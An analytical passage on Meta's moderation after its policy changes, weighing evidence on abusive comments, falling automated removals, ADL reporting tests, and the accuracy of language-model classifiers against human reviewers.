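The number of abusive comments more than tripled, mostly because there were more comments overall. Their share of all comments rose by only 28%, and bullying was no more common per comment than before. The total matters more for the lawmakers, since four times as many threats is a serious deterioration even if polite comments also increase. The rates are more useful as evidence about enforcement. Threats and targeted hate became about 70% more common per comment, which fits weaker enforcement.

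It also fits angrier politics, because Donald Trump returned to the presidency in the same month that Meta changed its policies. Meta had also begun recommending more political posts, which probably brought in some of the extra comments and may have drawn a different kind of commenter. The researchers used language models to classify the comments with about 79% accuracy, so a small shift in the models' errors could account for part of the 28%. Meta questioned the report's conclusions but said it couldn't comment fully without a detailed review. According to Ynetnews, many of the comments cited in the report disappeared shortly before publication.

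According to Ynetnews, Meta's automated removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. Some of the missing 17.8 million removals would have been mistakes, and others would have been of posts that the new rules allow, but half a million extra reports could make up for only a small fraction of the drop.

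To test how Instagram handles reports, researchers at the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 150 accounts and 103 posts that they considered hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 11 accounts and eight posts, or about 7%, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026). In 20 cases, Instagram replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report. Meta said its commitment to fighting antisemitism was unchanged.

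The ADL chose the items and judged them by its own standard, and some may have broken no Instagram rule, so the 7% doesn't measure Instagram's recall. The choice of standard also mattered in an earlier dispute. In 2025, the ADL ran automated classifiers over 337,763 comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress and blamed Meta's new policies for a rise in antisemitic abuse. According to JNS, Meta replied that all but one of the examples in that report would have been allowed under its old rules too. If that is right, the examples are weak evidence of the effect of the January changes. The 20 unreviewed reports are a bad sign for a system that waits for reports before it acts, whatever definition of hate is used.

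### Nudity and better detection

Between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta says it achieved this by deploying language models to close gaps in enforcement. Facebook's overall precision stayed at about 91%, so the models may have caught more violations without a matching increase in wrongful removals.

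Overall precision is weak evidence on this point, however, because nudity is a small part of what Facebook removes. If nudity accounted for 5% of removals and the precision of those removals dropped from 90% to 80%, overall precision would fall by only half a percentage point, which might well not show in a figure of "around 91%".

The change in measurement may also explain some of the decline in nudity. If Meta used similar language models to remove nudity and to label the samples, both could miss the same images, and measured prevalence would fall even if actual prevalence did not. To explain the whole decline, the new labelling would have to miss almost 30% of the violations that the old labelling recognised. That seems a lot for a category as visible as nudity, so at least part of the decline is probably real.

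Meta provides more direct evidence for a related rule, on adult sexual solicitation. Its AI systems caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. If "mistake rate" means the share of removals that were wrong, reviewers who caught 100 violations with a 20% mistake rate would also remove 25 harmless posts. The AI would catch 200 violations and remove about 17 harmless posts. A platform would then prefer the AI however it weighted the two errors.
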